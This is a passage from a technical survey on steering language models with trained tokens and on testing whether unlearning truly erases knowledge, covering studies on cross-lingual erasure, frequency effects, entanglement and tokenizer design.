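Park and colleagues compared neologisms with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model. They tested both on Mistral 7B Instruct with two target behaviours: giving answers of under 50 words and giving answers suitable for young schoolchildren. A neologism in this model has 4,096 trainable numbers, while their LoRA setup had about 3.4 million. Both methods used the same 1,030 questions, loss and training settings. GPT-4o-mini rated how child-friendly the answers were.

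| Method | Average words, short answers | Gap closed, % | Child-friendliness, 1–10 | Gap closed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 303.1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Training examples | 41.2 | 100 | 7.5 | 100 |
| Written instruction | 54.7 | 94.8 | 6.9 | 85.7 |
| New word | 53.0 | 95.5 | 6.1 | 69.2 |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5 | 5.7 | 60.3 |
| Both new words together | 81.7 | 84.5 | 4.1 | 23.4 |

The new words did better than LoRA on both behaviours, but the comparison is not a fair test of LoRA. The LoRA model sometimes repeated sentences until it reached the length limit, which inflated its average answer length. Its median answer was 75.5 words, equivalent to closing 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues also did not look for settings that suited LoRA, which they acknowledge limits the comparison.

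The written instruction is a more useful baseline. Without any training, it matched the new word on short answers and beat it on child-friendly ones. For behaviours that are easy to describe, a dedicated token therefore added little beyond a shorter prompt.

### Combining several words

If tokens work like words, a user should be able to combine several in one prompt. When Park and colleagues used two together, each had a weaker effect, and child-friendliness fell almost to its default level.

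Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained three new words together, using some training examples that combined two or three of the behaviours the words stood for. The behaviours were giving short answers, including more numbers, and giving answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. They scored each request by the harmonic mean of the success rates for the requested behaviours. On requests for all three, the new words scored 0.48 and examples in the prompt scored 0.39. Almost all of this advantage came from the third behaviour. When it was requested alone, the new word scored 0.67 and examples in the prompt scored 0.28. Examples in the prompt did better for short answers, scoring 0.92 against 0.74. A new word seems to help most when a behaviour is hard to convey by description or example.

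Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a separate token to combine behaviours. They first trained a token for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 50 to 70 words or writing in capitals. For each behaviour, they ran the same frozen model twice, once with a written instruction and once with the token in its place, and adjusted the token's embedding until the two output distributions matched. They then froze these embeddings and trained a joining token, placed between two behaviour tokens, to match the effect of two written instructions. A penalty kept the joining token's embedding orthogonal to those of the behaviour tokens so that it would not represent a behaviour itself.

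The joining token's training excluded four behaviours. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement. Each "new pair" or "new triple" contains at least one of the excluded behaviours.

| Method | Trained pairs | New pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Behaviour tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Behaviour tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 47.1 |
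| Behaviour tokens with the joining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Joining token plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 17.6 |

The joining token generalised to behaviours and numbers of behaviours that were absent from its training. However, tokens did not outperform written instructions in every model. On new pairs, Llama-3-8B scored 67.0% with tokens and 67.8% with instructions, and Gemma3-4B scored 37.4% with tokens and 39.9% with instructions. With three behaviours, the tokens' accuracy also depended more on their order.

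This is the closest these steering experiments come to comparing a dedicated token with a concept spelled out in several tokens. A single vector can do about as well as a phrase, and sometimes better. But Radevski and colleagues trained the vector for the task and left the phrase's embeddings unchanged, so the gains could come from the training rather than from using a single token.

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, used new tokens to represent procedures. They taught a small Qwen model to carry out operations on strings of digits, such as sorting or reversing them, and then froze it. They trained tokens for two further operations separately, and the model could still apply both in one problem. They used 20 tokens for each operation. Accuracy on familiar combinations was nearly perfect with five or more, so one token may be too few for an unfamiliar procedure.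 With more than 20, performance on unfamiliar combinations declined.

They also found that some existing words already prompt a model to apply a procedure. When models had to infer a logical operation from three examples, adding the name "XOR" raised their accuracy more than a written definition did, while adding "XNOR" did not help. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent books, so frequency alone could explain why only "XOR" helped.

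### Steering through the output embeddings

A new input embedding affects what the model computes from the prompt. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, had earlier steered models from the other end. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces the output embedding e_v of every token v with

e′_v = (I + εW)e_v

I is the identity matrix, W is a trained matrix shared by all tokens, and ε sets the direction and strength of the steering. If c is the model's final state, the score for token v changes from c · e_v to c · e_v + ε(c · We_v).

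Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the second one reflects how insulting a word is. Let W turn any vector (a, b) into (0, −b). The word *slow* is at (2, 0) and *stupid* is at (0.5, 1.5). If the final state is (1, 1), both words score 2 and are equally likely. With ε = 0.5, *slow* stays where it is and *stupid* moves to (0.5, 0.75), so its score falls to 1.25. If these were the only two words, the probability of *stupid* would fall from 50% to 32%. With ε = −0.5, it would instead rise to 68%.

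LM-Steer learns W from labelled text, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. In the largest GPT-2 model that Han, Xu and colleagues steered, W has about 0.2% as many parameters as the model. They tested the smallest GPT-2 by generating 25 continuations of each harmless prompt and scoring the most toxic one from 0 to 1. Steering lowered the average score from 0.527 to 0.296, but it also made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 25.5 to 36.9. On neutral prompts, the share of continuations with positive sentiment rose from 50% to 90% when they steered towards positive text, and fell to 10% when they steered towards negative text.

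Users can adjust the strength by changing ε, or combine two styles by adding their matrices. The method mainly affects word choice, as its authors acknowledge. When Radevski and colleagues applied LM-Steer to exact requirements such as word counts and languages, only 18.1% of answers met both requirements in a pair used in training. They note that it was poorly suited to such constraints.

LM-Steer acts only on the last step, so the model computes the same final state for a given text as before. The method makes toxic words less likely without removing what the earlier layers encode about them, and setting ε to zero restores the original model.

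### Calling up a behaviour and removing it

One embedding row can be enough to trigger a behaviour, but this does not show that the behaviour is stored there. For example, the new word for wrong answers made Gemma answer questions incorrectly, even though the model still had all the knowledge it needed to answer them correctly. Someone who tested it only with that word in the prompt could easily conclude that it had lost the knowledge.

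Deleting a neologism's row does not remove the behaviour either. It returns the model to its original state, in which other prompts can produce much the same result, as "lack" and the written instructions in both sets of experiments did. According to earlier theoretical work that Berthon and colleagues summarise, prompt tuning can teach a model a task only if the task is close enough to its original training for the weights to contain the necessary circuits. The same should apply to neologisms, since training them also leaves those weights frozen. EMBER is a more serious attempt at removal because subtracting from existing embeddings damages a route the model already uses, but it also leaves the later layers intact.

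A developer could also train the rest of the model with the new token in the prompt, but *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) found that removing such a token afterwards hides the unwanted behaviour without deleting it.

An embedding can nevertheless store information of its own. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one input vector at a time to make a frozen model reproduce a particular text, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. The method worked equally well for stories published after the model's release, which the model could not have memorised.

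Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so the model's weights supplied some of those tokens. Kuratov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen words, and one vector still held up to 792 tokens. Deleting that vector would remove the sequences completely, because the weights could not have contained them. This is the only case here where deleting a row would erase the information. Reciting a text is also a narrower ability than using its facts to answer new questions.

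Trained vectors are therefore unreliable for checking whether erasure has worked. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these vectors could extract the supposedly erased information from base, fine-tuned and unlearned models alike, so recovering a text this way does not show that the model's weights still contain it.

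## Testing removal and separating the token's effect from frequency

Specially trained vectors are an unreliable check on erasure, so developers have to rely mainly on asking the model questions, and the result depends heavily on how they ask. A model can fail a direct question about a fact and still pick the same fact from a list, give it in another language or recover it after a little retraining. Anyone comparing concepts with and without their own tokens also has to separate the effect of the token from the effect of frequency.

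### What to test

A claim that a model has lost its knowledge of a concept should hold up in all of these tests.

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Open and multiple-choice questions | The model no longer writes the answer but still recognises it |
| Paraphrases and new question formats | The edit works only for the wording used during erasure |
| Aliases and descriptions that avoid the name | The edit disabled the name and left the facts in place |
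| Other languages and scripts | Different tokens still lead to the facts |
| Other segmentations of the same text | The edit covers only the standard segmentation |
| Relearning on related text | The knowledge is hidden but intact |
| Questions about similar topics, and general benchmarks | The edit damaged other knowledge |

Each test needs a score from before the edit for comparison. The highest score after the edit matters most, because someone who wants the information needs only one approach that works. Averaging the scores for the target concept would hide the problems the tests are meant to find. Relearning often produces the highest score. After erasure with RMU, for example, relearning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 23% back to 70%.

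### Changing the form of the question

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) provide the most direct evidence on question formats in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. They tried to erase knowledge of 200 famous people from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then asked about those people in four formats: direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and direct questions that the model had to answer one character at a time.

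The table shows the average probability, in percent, that Llama gave to the correct answer. Gradient ascent trains the model to make texts about the person less likely, and refusal training teaches it to reply "I don't know". ROCR is Ye and colleagues' own method.

| Format | Before erasure | Gradient ascent | Refusal training | ROCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 46.1 | 26.5 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
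| Fill in the blank | 77.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 | 31.3 |
| Multiple choice | 71.5 | 57.2 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
| One character at a time | 42.5 | 36.3 | 34.3 | 30.3 |

Refusal training reduced the probability of the correct answer by 58% for direct questions, which resemble its training examples, but by less than 6% for multiple-choice questions. Guessing alone would keep the multiple-choice probability above zero, but it was still 67.4% after training, close to its original value.

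Gradient ascent does not depend on a question format, and it worked about equally well on direct questions and fill-in-the-blank prompts. It did much worse when the model had to spell out its answer, reducing the answer's probability by 15% instead of 42%. A spelled-out answer states the same fact with different tokens from the ones that training had suppressed. Ye and colleagues conclude that such methods may weaken links between particular tokens and leave the knowledge itself in place. However, their test changes only the tokens of the answer and not those of the person's name, so it does not show whether a dedicated token for the name makes a difference.

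The results for Mistral show why testers also need questions about people the model should remember. NPO, a more stable relative of gradient ascent, reduced the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for people the model was supposed to forget, but also by 72% for those it was supposed to remember, so most of the effect was general damage.

ROCR works much like ROME, but it maps the key at the last token of a name to the internal state for someone else. For example, it can make the model treat Stephen King as Donald Trump. On Llama, it was the most effective of the five methods in every format, and it lowered the probability of correct answers about other people by only 2% to 8%.

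A model that confuses King with Trump may still store everything it knew about King. A tester could check this by asking about "the author of *The Shining*", which identifies him without using the tokens of his name. None of the four formats does this. Like ROCR, Han and colleagues' method CAE edits at the last token of the name. CAE was much less effective on questions that left the name out, so ROCR may well have the same weakness.

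### Changing the language or script

Translating a question usually changes the tokens as well as the wording. Three studies from 2026 tested whether erasing knowledge in one language also erases it in others, using translations of TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. The authors don't exist, so a model can know about them only from the researchers' fine-tuning.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on information about the authors, using one language for each version. They then trained each version, in one language at a time, to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of the authors. They used a second model to judge whether the answers meant the same as the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about those two authors, calculated from the average changes the paper reports,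 when the questions were in the language of the original fine-tuning.

| Facts learned in | Before erasure | Erased in English | Erased in Chinese | Erased in German | Erased in Russian | Erased in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 86 | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| German | 90 | 49 | 87 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 89 | 84 | 5 | 92 |
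| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 82 | 70 | 83 | 4 |

Erasure was nearly complete when it used the language in which the model had learned the facts, and usually weak otherwise. The main exception was erasure in English, which roughly halved the scores for facts learned in German and Turkish. All three languages use the Latin alphabet, so an author's name probably keeps its spelling and most of its tokens across them. But a shared alphabet is not enough for erasure to carry over, since erasure in Turkish lowered the score for facts learned in German only from 90 to 82. Xiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to script, language family and the amount of text in each language in the model's original training data. They did not compare the tokens directly.

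The experiment also shows how a tester can mistake a language problem for erasure. Before any erasure, the model that had learned the facts in English answered only 11% of the German questions correctly. When the researchers instructed it to reply to German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. It could interpret the questions but could not produce the answers in German. Testers who ask questions in another language should therefore also request replies in the language the model learned the facts in.

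Erasure seems to affect mainly this last step. The internal states changed little in the early and middle layers and mostly in the later ones. Xiang and colleagues estimated the typical shift caused by erasing knowledge of other authors, then reversed it in the model under test. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma-2-9B without retraining. They tuned the strength of this correction on the erased authors themselves, so these figures are upper limits for the method.

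In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues also found that erasure stays mostly within one language. They taught the 8-billion-parameter model Aya-Expanse the same facts in ten languages and tried three methods of erasure, with similar patterns for each. Of the types of linguistic similarity they compared, similarity in syntax best predicted how far erasure would spread. This is some evidence against an explanation based only on tokens, since languages with similar syntax can share hardly any tokens.

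Changing the script within one language comes closer to isolating the effect of the tokens. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tested Hindi questions in Devanagari and in Latin letters, and Chinese questions in characters and in pinyin, the standard romanization. Erasure in English carried over better to the romanized versions. The words and their meaning were the same, so the tokens could plausibly explain the difference. However, a model has also seen much less Hindi in Latin letters than in Devanagari, so it may have learned the facts better in one script than in the other.

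Most methods in this study failed to erase facts in languages other than the one used for training. The exception was UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, which removes a set of directions from the model's weights. It worked even better when they erased the facts in every language but one and tested the model in the remaining language. A developer can apply this result by including several languages and scripts in the erasure data, even without knowing why erasure spreads.

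*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that, after an edit or erasure, 38.6% of alternative segmentations still returned the original answer, even within one language and script. Broadening an edit to cover more of these segmentations caused wider changes to neighbouring knowledge.

### Frequent knowledge is harder to erase

Even with a full set of tests, simply comparing concepts that have their own tokens with concepts that do not would be misleading, because byte-pair encoding favours frequent strings.

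In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) show that frequency has an effect of its own. They generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each stating a birthday, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Biographies of one sixth of the people, the high-count group, appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. Another sixth formed a low-count group. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, from scratch on these texts and also taught them to answer questions about half of the people.

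They then trained the models to stop answering questions about one group and tested the result in two ways. They asked the models questions, such as which company a person worked for, and checked whether the models could complete a biography when given its beginning.

In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on questions about employers pushed accuracy below 20% for both groups. However, the model could still complete about 20 percentage points more of the frequent biographies, a difference that was not visible in question accuracy. The gap persisted in the larger models, which also retained more of the biographies overall while losing the ability to answer questions. When Krishnan and colleagues trained the models to reply "I don't know" instead, completion stayed at 98% or above for both groups, so this method suppressed the answers without removing the facts.

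The names in the two groups came from the same lists of first, middle and last names, so the tokenizer should have split them similarly. The experiment therefore shows that frequency makes erasure harder when tokenization is roughly constant.

Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other. They then tried to erase 100 frequent or 100 rare facts from each of three sets.

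| Type of fact | Median count, rare facts | Median count, frequent facts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

The rare facts were consistently easier to erase. For frequent facts, the model either kept answering the questions or stopped answering but still recognised the right answer. When it stopped answering, its score on a true-or-false test stayed at 99% or more of the original level.

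This second experiment does not separate tokenization from frequency. The frequent capitals include Paris and Beijing, which many tokenizers store whole, while the rare ones include Aruba's capital, Oranjestad, which most would split. The invented biographies make frequency the more likely explanation, but the OLMo results cannot show whether tokenization also contributed.

Dedicated tokens might even have had the opposite effect from the one a direct comparison suggests. Suppose that a dedicated token makes erasure 5 points more complete and that high frequency makes it 15 points less complete (both numbers are invented). If all the frequent concepts have their own tokens and none of the rare ones do, a direct comparison will suggest that dedicated tokens make erasure 10 points less complete. Correcting for frequency would require comparing concepts that are equally common but differ in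 whether they have their own token.

### Other causes of difficulty

Matching concepts by frequency would not be enough, because other properties also affect how hard they are to erase. One is entanglement, or how closely the model's representations of the unwanted material overlap with those of the material it should keep. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied this in image classifiers and measured it with the score

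ES = (V_R + V_S) / (½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²))

Here R is the set of examples to keep and S is the set to forget. Their means are μ_R and μ_S, and μ is the mean of all the examples. V_R and V_S are the average squared distances of each set's examples from that set's mean.

In a hypothetical one-dimensional case, the examples to keep are at 0 and 2 and those to forget are at 10 and 12. The means are 1 and 11, the overall mean is 6, and the score is 2/25 = 0.08. If the examples to forget are instead at 1 and 3, the sets overlap and the score rises to 2/0.25 = 8.

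Zhao and colleagues selected groups of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. Every erasure method they tried did worse when entanglement was high, especially the methods that retrain the model on the unwanted images with wrong labels. The same could apply to names, since an edit aimed at one person may also affect another whose name ends in the same token. Giving a name its own token might reduce this overlap in the embeddings, but a model's early layers can also separate names that share tokens. No one has measured entanglement for names.

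They also found that images are harder to forget when the model has memorised them. They define memorisation as the probability that a model classifies an image correctly after training on the full dataset, minus that probability when the image is left out of training. Memorised images tend to be unusual, which seems to conflict with the finding that frequent knowledge is harder to erase.

The two studies set different targets, though. Zhao and colleagues want the edited classifier to behave like one that never saw the image. Both classifiers would label a typical picture of a cat the same way, so there is little to erase. But a model can't infer an invented person's employer from other biographies, and repeating that fact only strengthens what the model has learned.

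Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for the cause inside the model. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that contribute most to a given answer. They used an erasure method to find TOFU facts that disappeared easily and facts that resisted, and extracted a typical circuit for each group. They then scored every fact by how similar its own circuit was to each of the two:

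difficulty = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

In this formula, s_E is the similarity to the easy circuit and s_H is the similarity to the hard one. For example, a fact with s_E = 0.9 and s_H = 0.6 has a difficulty of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The difficulty scores predicted the results of four erasure methods. After erasure, the standard set of facts averaged 57.8 on a scale where 100 means the model's answers no longer overlap with the correct ones. A set chosen for high difficulty scores averaged 43.7, and one chosen for low scores averaged 61.1. The easy facts relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while the hard ones relied more on late connections that lead directly to the output.

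Cheng and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.02) between input length and difficulty score. This is weak evidence that the number of tokens does not matter, because they measured the length of the whole input, not the name, and the score only predicts difficulty. *Ji Yeon*, part of an invented author's name, is one of the most common word pairs in both the easy and the hard sets, which suggests that facts involving the same name can differ in difficulty.

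The wording of the training data also affects removal. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on the same invented facts, with each fact stated in a single sentence in one version and in several paraphrases in another. In 44 of 48 comparisons, the model trained on paraphrases did as well or better at losing the unwanted facts while keeping the rest.

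This result may be compatible with the finding about frequent biographies, even though paraphrases also repeat facts. Wu and colleagues paraphrased all the facts, including those the model should keep, whereas Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and rare facts in the same model. Paraphrasing everything may make erasure more selective, while repeating one fact more often than others may make that fact harder to remove.

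Wu and colleagues found selective erasure especially difficult when the same passage contained both unwanted and wanted facts. They measured selectivity on a scale where 0.5 means the model loses both kinds at the same rate. With ordinary biographical passages, most results fell between 0.45 and 0.57. When they rewrote the passages to give each fact its own sentence, the results improved by 0.09 to 0.14. A comparison of tokens would therefore have to use facts that are worded and arranged the same way in the training text.

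### Comparing strings at the vocabulary cutoff

Lesci and colleagues compared strings just inside the vocabulary with strings just outside it, which is one way to match strings by frequency. Their statistical method, regression discontinuity, can also be used with outcomes other than a string's probability, including how well erasure succeeds.

Every possible entry v has a rank r_v, the step at which byte-pair encoding would add it, and the vocabulary contains the entries up to some rank K.

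Let Y_v be the average log-probability that the model gives to the string's characters in the places where they occur. The effect of the entry is the jump in the expected value of Y at the cutoff:

ψ = lim(k → K from below) E[Y_v | r_v = k] − lim(k → K from above) E[Y_v | r_v = k]

There are too few strings exactly at the cutoff to measure this directly. Lesci and colleagues therefore took a window of 5,000 strings around it and chose the function f and the number ψ that minimise

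Σ (Y_v − f(r_v) − ψW_v)²

W_v is 1 if the string is in the vocabulary and 0 otherwise. The function f, a straight line in the main analysis, captures the gradual change in Y as strings become rarer, and ψ is the remaining sudden change at the cutoff.

For the smallest model, with a cutoff of 32,000, the estimated log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for those outside it. These values correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 2,250 and 1 in 40,000. The difference, 2.88, is the logarithm of the roughly 17-fold effect reported earlier. With WordPiece, a tokenizer that chooses its entries by a different rule, the effect reached 2.51. In the largest model, it was about 1.

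The estimate was stable as long as the window included at least 1,000 strings on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar results. More training did not remove the effect. In the smallest model, the effect fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps and then grew slowly until training ended. A string's probability also varied much more across contexts when the string had no vocabulary entry of its own.

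This method measures the effect only near the cutoff, which is its main limitation for erasure. A string that just missed the vocabulary is usually split into two tokens, whereas the names of private individuals are often split into more and are much rarer. A researcher also has to know which strings would have been added to the vocabulary next. Developers rarely publish that list, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own tokenizers and models.

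### Designing the missing experiment

A researcher could adapt this method to erasure by replacing the log-probability with a measure of how much knowledge the model loses. For four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a suitable measure is

R = (accuracy before erasure − accuracy after relearning) / (accuracy before erasure − 25)

If accuracy starts at 85% and is 40% after erasure and relearning, R is 45/60 = 0.75. An R of 1 would mean that the concept was completely removed and relearning could not restore it. The researcher would erase each concept from a fresh copy of the model and look for a jump in R at the cutoff.

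Enough suitable concepts may be hard to find, because many of the strings near a cutoff are word fragments, inflected forms or ordinary words with no clear set of facts attached. The researcher could instead invent names and adjust how often they appear in the tokenizer's corpus, so that some just make the vocabulary and others just miss it. The model's training data could then include the same number of passages about each name to keep exposure equal.

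A more direct approach is to train twin models whose tokenizers differ in only a few entries. Suppose a researcher invents 200 people with one-word names and writes the same number of biographies about each from the same templates. Tokenizer A has dedicated tokens for 100 of the names, and tokenizer B has them for the other 100. The rest of the vocabulary is identical, and both models are trained on the same texts in the same order. Each name then has a dedicated token in one model and is split into subwords in the other, but appears equally often and in the same text in both.

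For a fair comparison, the split names should be made of pieces that also appear in ordinary words, or the pieces would act almost like dedicated tokens. Each dedicated name needs vocabulary entries for its forms with and without a leading space, and it has to appear often enough for the model to learn a good embedding for it. Every person should have an alias that both tokenizers split in the same way. Questions that use the alias can then show whether removal erased the facts or only stopped the model from retrieving them by the original name.

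The researcher would apply the same erasure methods to both models, with settings chosen on a separate set of people. One method should edit embeddings, as EMBER does, and another should edit the MLP layers at the last token of the name. A third could retrain the whole model without targeting any token. The researcher would then run all the tests listed above and compare results at equal damage to other knowledge, because otherwise a concept could seem easier to erase only because the edit was stronger.

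The table shows four possible outcomes for one erasure method. The figures are invented accuracies on multiple-choice questions after erasure and relearning. Accuracy before erasure was 85% in each case.

| Dedicated token: name / alias | Subword split: name / alias | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 / 37 | 60 / 62 | The dedicated token makes the facts easier to erase |
| 35 / 80 | 60 / 80 | It makes the name easier to disable, but the facts remain |
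| 50 / 52 | 51 / 52 | It makes no difference |
| 60 / 62 | 35 / 37 | It makes the facts harder to erase |

If the researcher asked only questions that used the name, the first two outcomes would look identical. The second seems most likely for an embedding edit, because later layers appear to hold many of the facts and early layers can often rebuild a word from its pieces. An edit to the MLP layers acts after the model has joined the pieces, so the third outcome would be less surprising for common names.

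A dedicated token could also make erasure more specific without making it more complete. This would be the case if accuracy after the edit were the same for both versions of a name, but editing the split name caused more errors on words that share its pieces. Tests of unrelated knowledge should therefore include such words.

Two hundred people would probably be enough to detect a moderate effect. If the difference between the two versions of a name had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the average difference would have a standard error of 20/√200 = 1.4 points, and the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a true effect of about 4 points. This calculation treats each person as an independent case, but all 200 share the same pair of models, so the researcher would need to repeat the training with several random starting points.

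That means the experiment takes a lot of compute for large models. Lesci and colleagues rejected training a separate model for each tokenizer as impractical, and noted that it would measure the average effect for a type of model instead of the effect in one particular model. Compute is less of an obstacle here because one pair of models can test 200 names, and the biography experiments by Krishnan and colleagues needed models no larger than 210 million parameters.

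The same design could measure the effects of tokens and frequency together. If half of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, the researcher could see whether a dedicated token offsets some of the difficulty that frequency adds, and whether it matters more for rare names, whose pieces models join less reliably. Repeating the test at several model sizes would be important because a vocabulary entry had less effect on a string's probability in larger models, and it might also have less effect on erasure.

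## Adding, omitting and deleting vocabulary entries

A developer who controls the tokenizer can give a name its own token, leave the name out of the vocabulary before training, or delete its entry afterwards. Each choice changes how the model reads and writes the name, but none removes the facts the model learns from text about it.

### Giving a concept its own token

Ordinary byte-pair encoding can give *Hogwarts* a dedicated token but not *Harry Potter*, because its merges stop at spaces. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit. Its tokenizer builds a vocabulary in the usual way up to a chosen size, then also allows merges across spaces. In the paper's best model, the first stage produced 180,000 of the 200,000 entries.

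The second stage still picks the most frequent pairs, so it mostly adds everyday phrases such as *by accident*, *for a living* and *in the long run*. The name of a rare pathogen or a private person would almost never be frequent enough, so a designer would have to add it by hand. Phrase entries can also increase the number of tokens that refer to a concept. The SuperBPE vocabulary contains *the earth* as a single token, so editing the embedding of *earth* would leave that phrase's embedding unchanged.

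Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, vocabulary size and training compute, but different tokenizers. The SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% across 30 tasks, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary one, and scored 44.7% against 36.5% on MMLU. But when the models had to write out facts themselves, the scores hardly differed: 61.3% against 60.6% on TriviaQA, and 41.8% against 42.1% on Jeopardy questions. The SuperBPE model's advantage can't be credited to the tokens alone, because it was also trained on about 41% more text, as its longer tokens fit more text into the same compute.

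These two models are close to the twin models needed to test erasure, although their vocabularies differ in thousands of entries and they were trained on different amounts of text. No known study has tried to erase the same concept from both.

Building several candidate vocabularies now takes little time compared with training a model on each one. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) reduced the time to train a SuperBPE tokenizer on one gigabyte of text to about ten minutes, a more than 600-fold speedup.

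### What an entry costs

Each entry adds one row to the embedding matrix and, if the matrices are untied, one column to the output matrix. For 10,000 extra entries in a model whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, this comes to

10,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 81,920,000 parameters

That is about 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model, or 164 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Tying the matrices would halve it. In a larger, real example, Liu and colleagues' models have 8.12 billion parameters, while OLMo 2 7B, with the same design but a smaller vocabulary, has 7.30 billion. The difference is equivalent to about 100,000 entries at this width.

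A designer could therefore add dedicated tokens for thousands of sensitive names. It is harder to provide enough training examples of each token for the model to learn a useful embedding.

### Adding a token after training

A developer can also add an entry to a finished model's vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did this using the representation that the model already forms when it joins the pieces of a split word.

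1. They run the word through the model and find the earliest layer at which the vector for the last piece is enough to make the model write the whole word. If no layer works, they leave the word out.
2. They convert that vector into an input embedding ê and an output vector û. For this they use two linear maps, fitted on words that already have their own tokens, because for those words both the internal vector and the right answer are known.
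3. They refine the results with two matrices shared by all the new words: e = ê + W_E ê and u = û + W_U û. Both matrices start at zero, and a training run of up to 30 minutes on one GPU adjusts them while the rest of the model stays frozen.

They tested Llama2-7B on predicting the next word, and compared their entries with ones made by averaging the vectors of a word's pieces. For added words, they counted a prediction as correct if the model chose either the new token or the first of the word's original pieces.

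| Test text | Added words, original vocabulary, % | Added words, averaged pieces, % | Added words, joined representation, % | All words, original, % | All words, joined representation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2 | 17.8 | 28.4 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0 | 17.1 | 25.9 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3 | 11.9 | 41.4 | 53.5 | 53.2 |

In Arabic, nearly all the correct predictions used the new token. On English Wikipedia text, only about 60% did, and for the rest the model began to spell the word from its old pieces.

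Deleting the new entry would not remove the knowledge, because the new token is a shortcut to facts that the model already had. Those facts remain in the later layers, and the model can still reach them through the word's original pieces. Without the new entry, the tokenizer would split the word again and the model would read it as before. Tokens whose embeddings developers train to trigger a behaviour have the same weakness.

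### Leaving a name out before training

To predict text well, a model has to learn what a name refers to, even if a designer has left the name out of the vocabulary to limit that learning. The tokenizer then splits the name wherever it occurs, but the sentences around it are unchanged. Training therefore still adjusts the layers that join the name's pieces and the layers that recall facts about it. Most names already reach models in pieces, and models can recall a great deal about many of them.

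Omitting a name from the vocabulary also makes a model less likely to write it, but training removes most of this effect. Lesci and colleagues show that an untrained model with 32,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1/32,000, so a name that takes two tokens is about 32,000 times less likely than a name that takes one. After training, the ratio fell to about 17 in the smallest model and was lower in larger ones. Omission therefore makes a trained model somewhat less likely to write a name, at least for names near the cutoff.

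To prevent the model from learning the facts, the developer has to remove the text that states them, and then it makes little difference whether the name has an entry. Omitting the entry but keeping the text may make the facts harder to remove later, because a method like EMBER would have no dedicated embedding to edit.

Omitting an entry can also change how other words are split. In the small vocabulary built earlier, the tokenizer forms *newest* by merging new + est•. Without *new*, it could not make that merge and would split *newest* into ne + w + est•. *Pruned BPE* (2026) avoids this by hiding unwanted entries from the model but keeping them as internal steps in the tokenizer, so that it can still form longer words. Its experiments measure only the length of the encoded text and do not test any language models.

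### Deleting an entry after training

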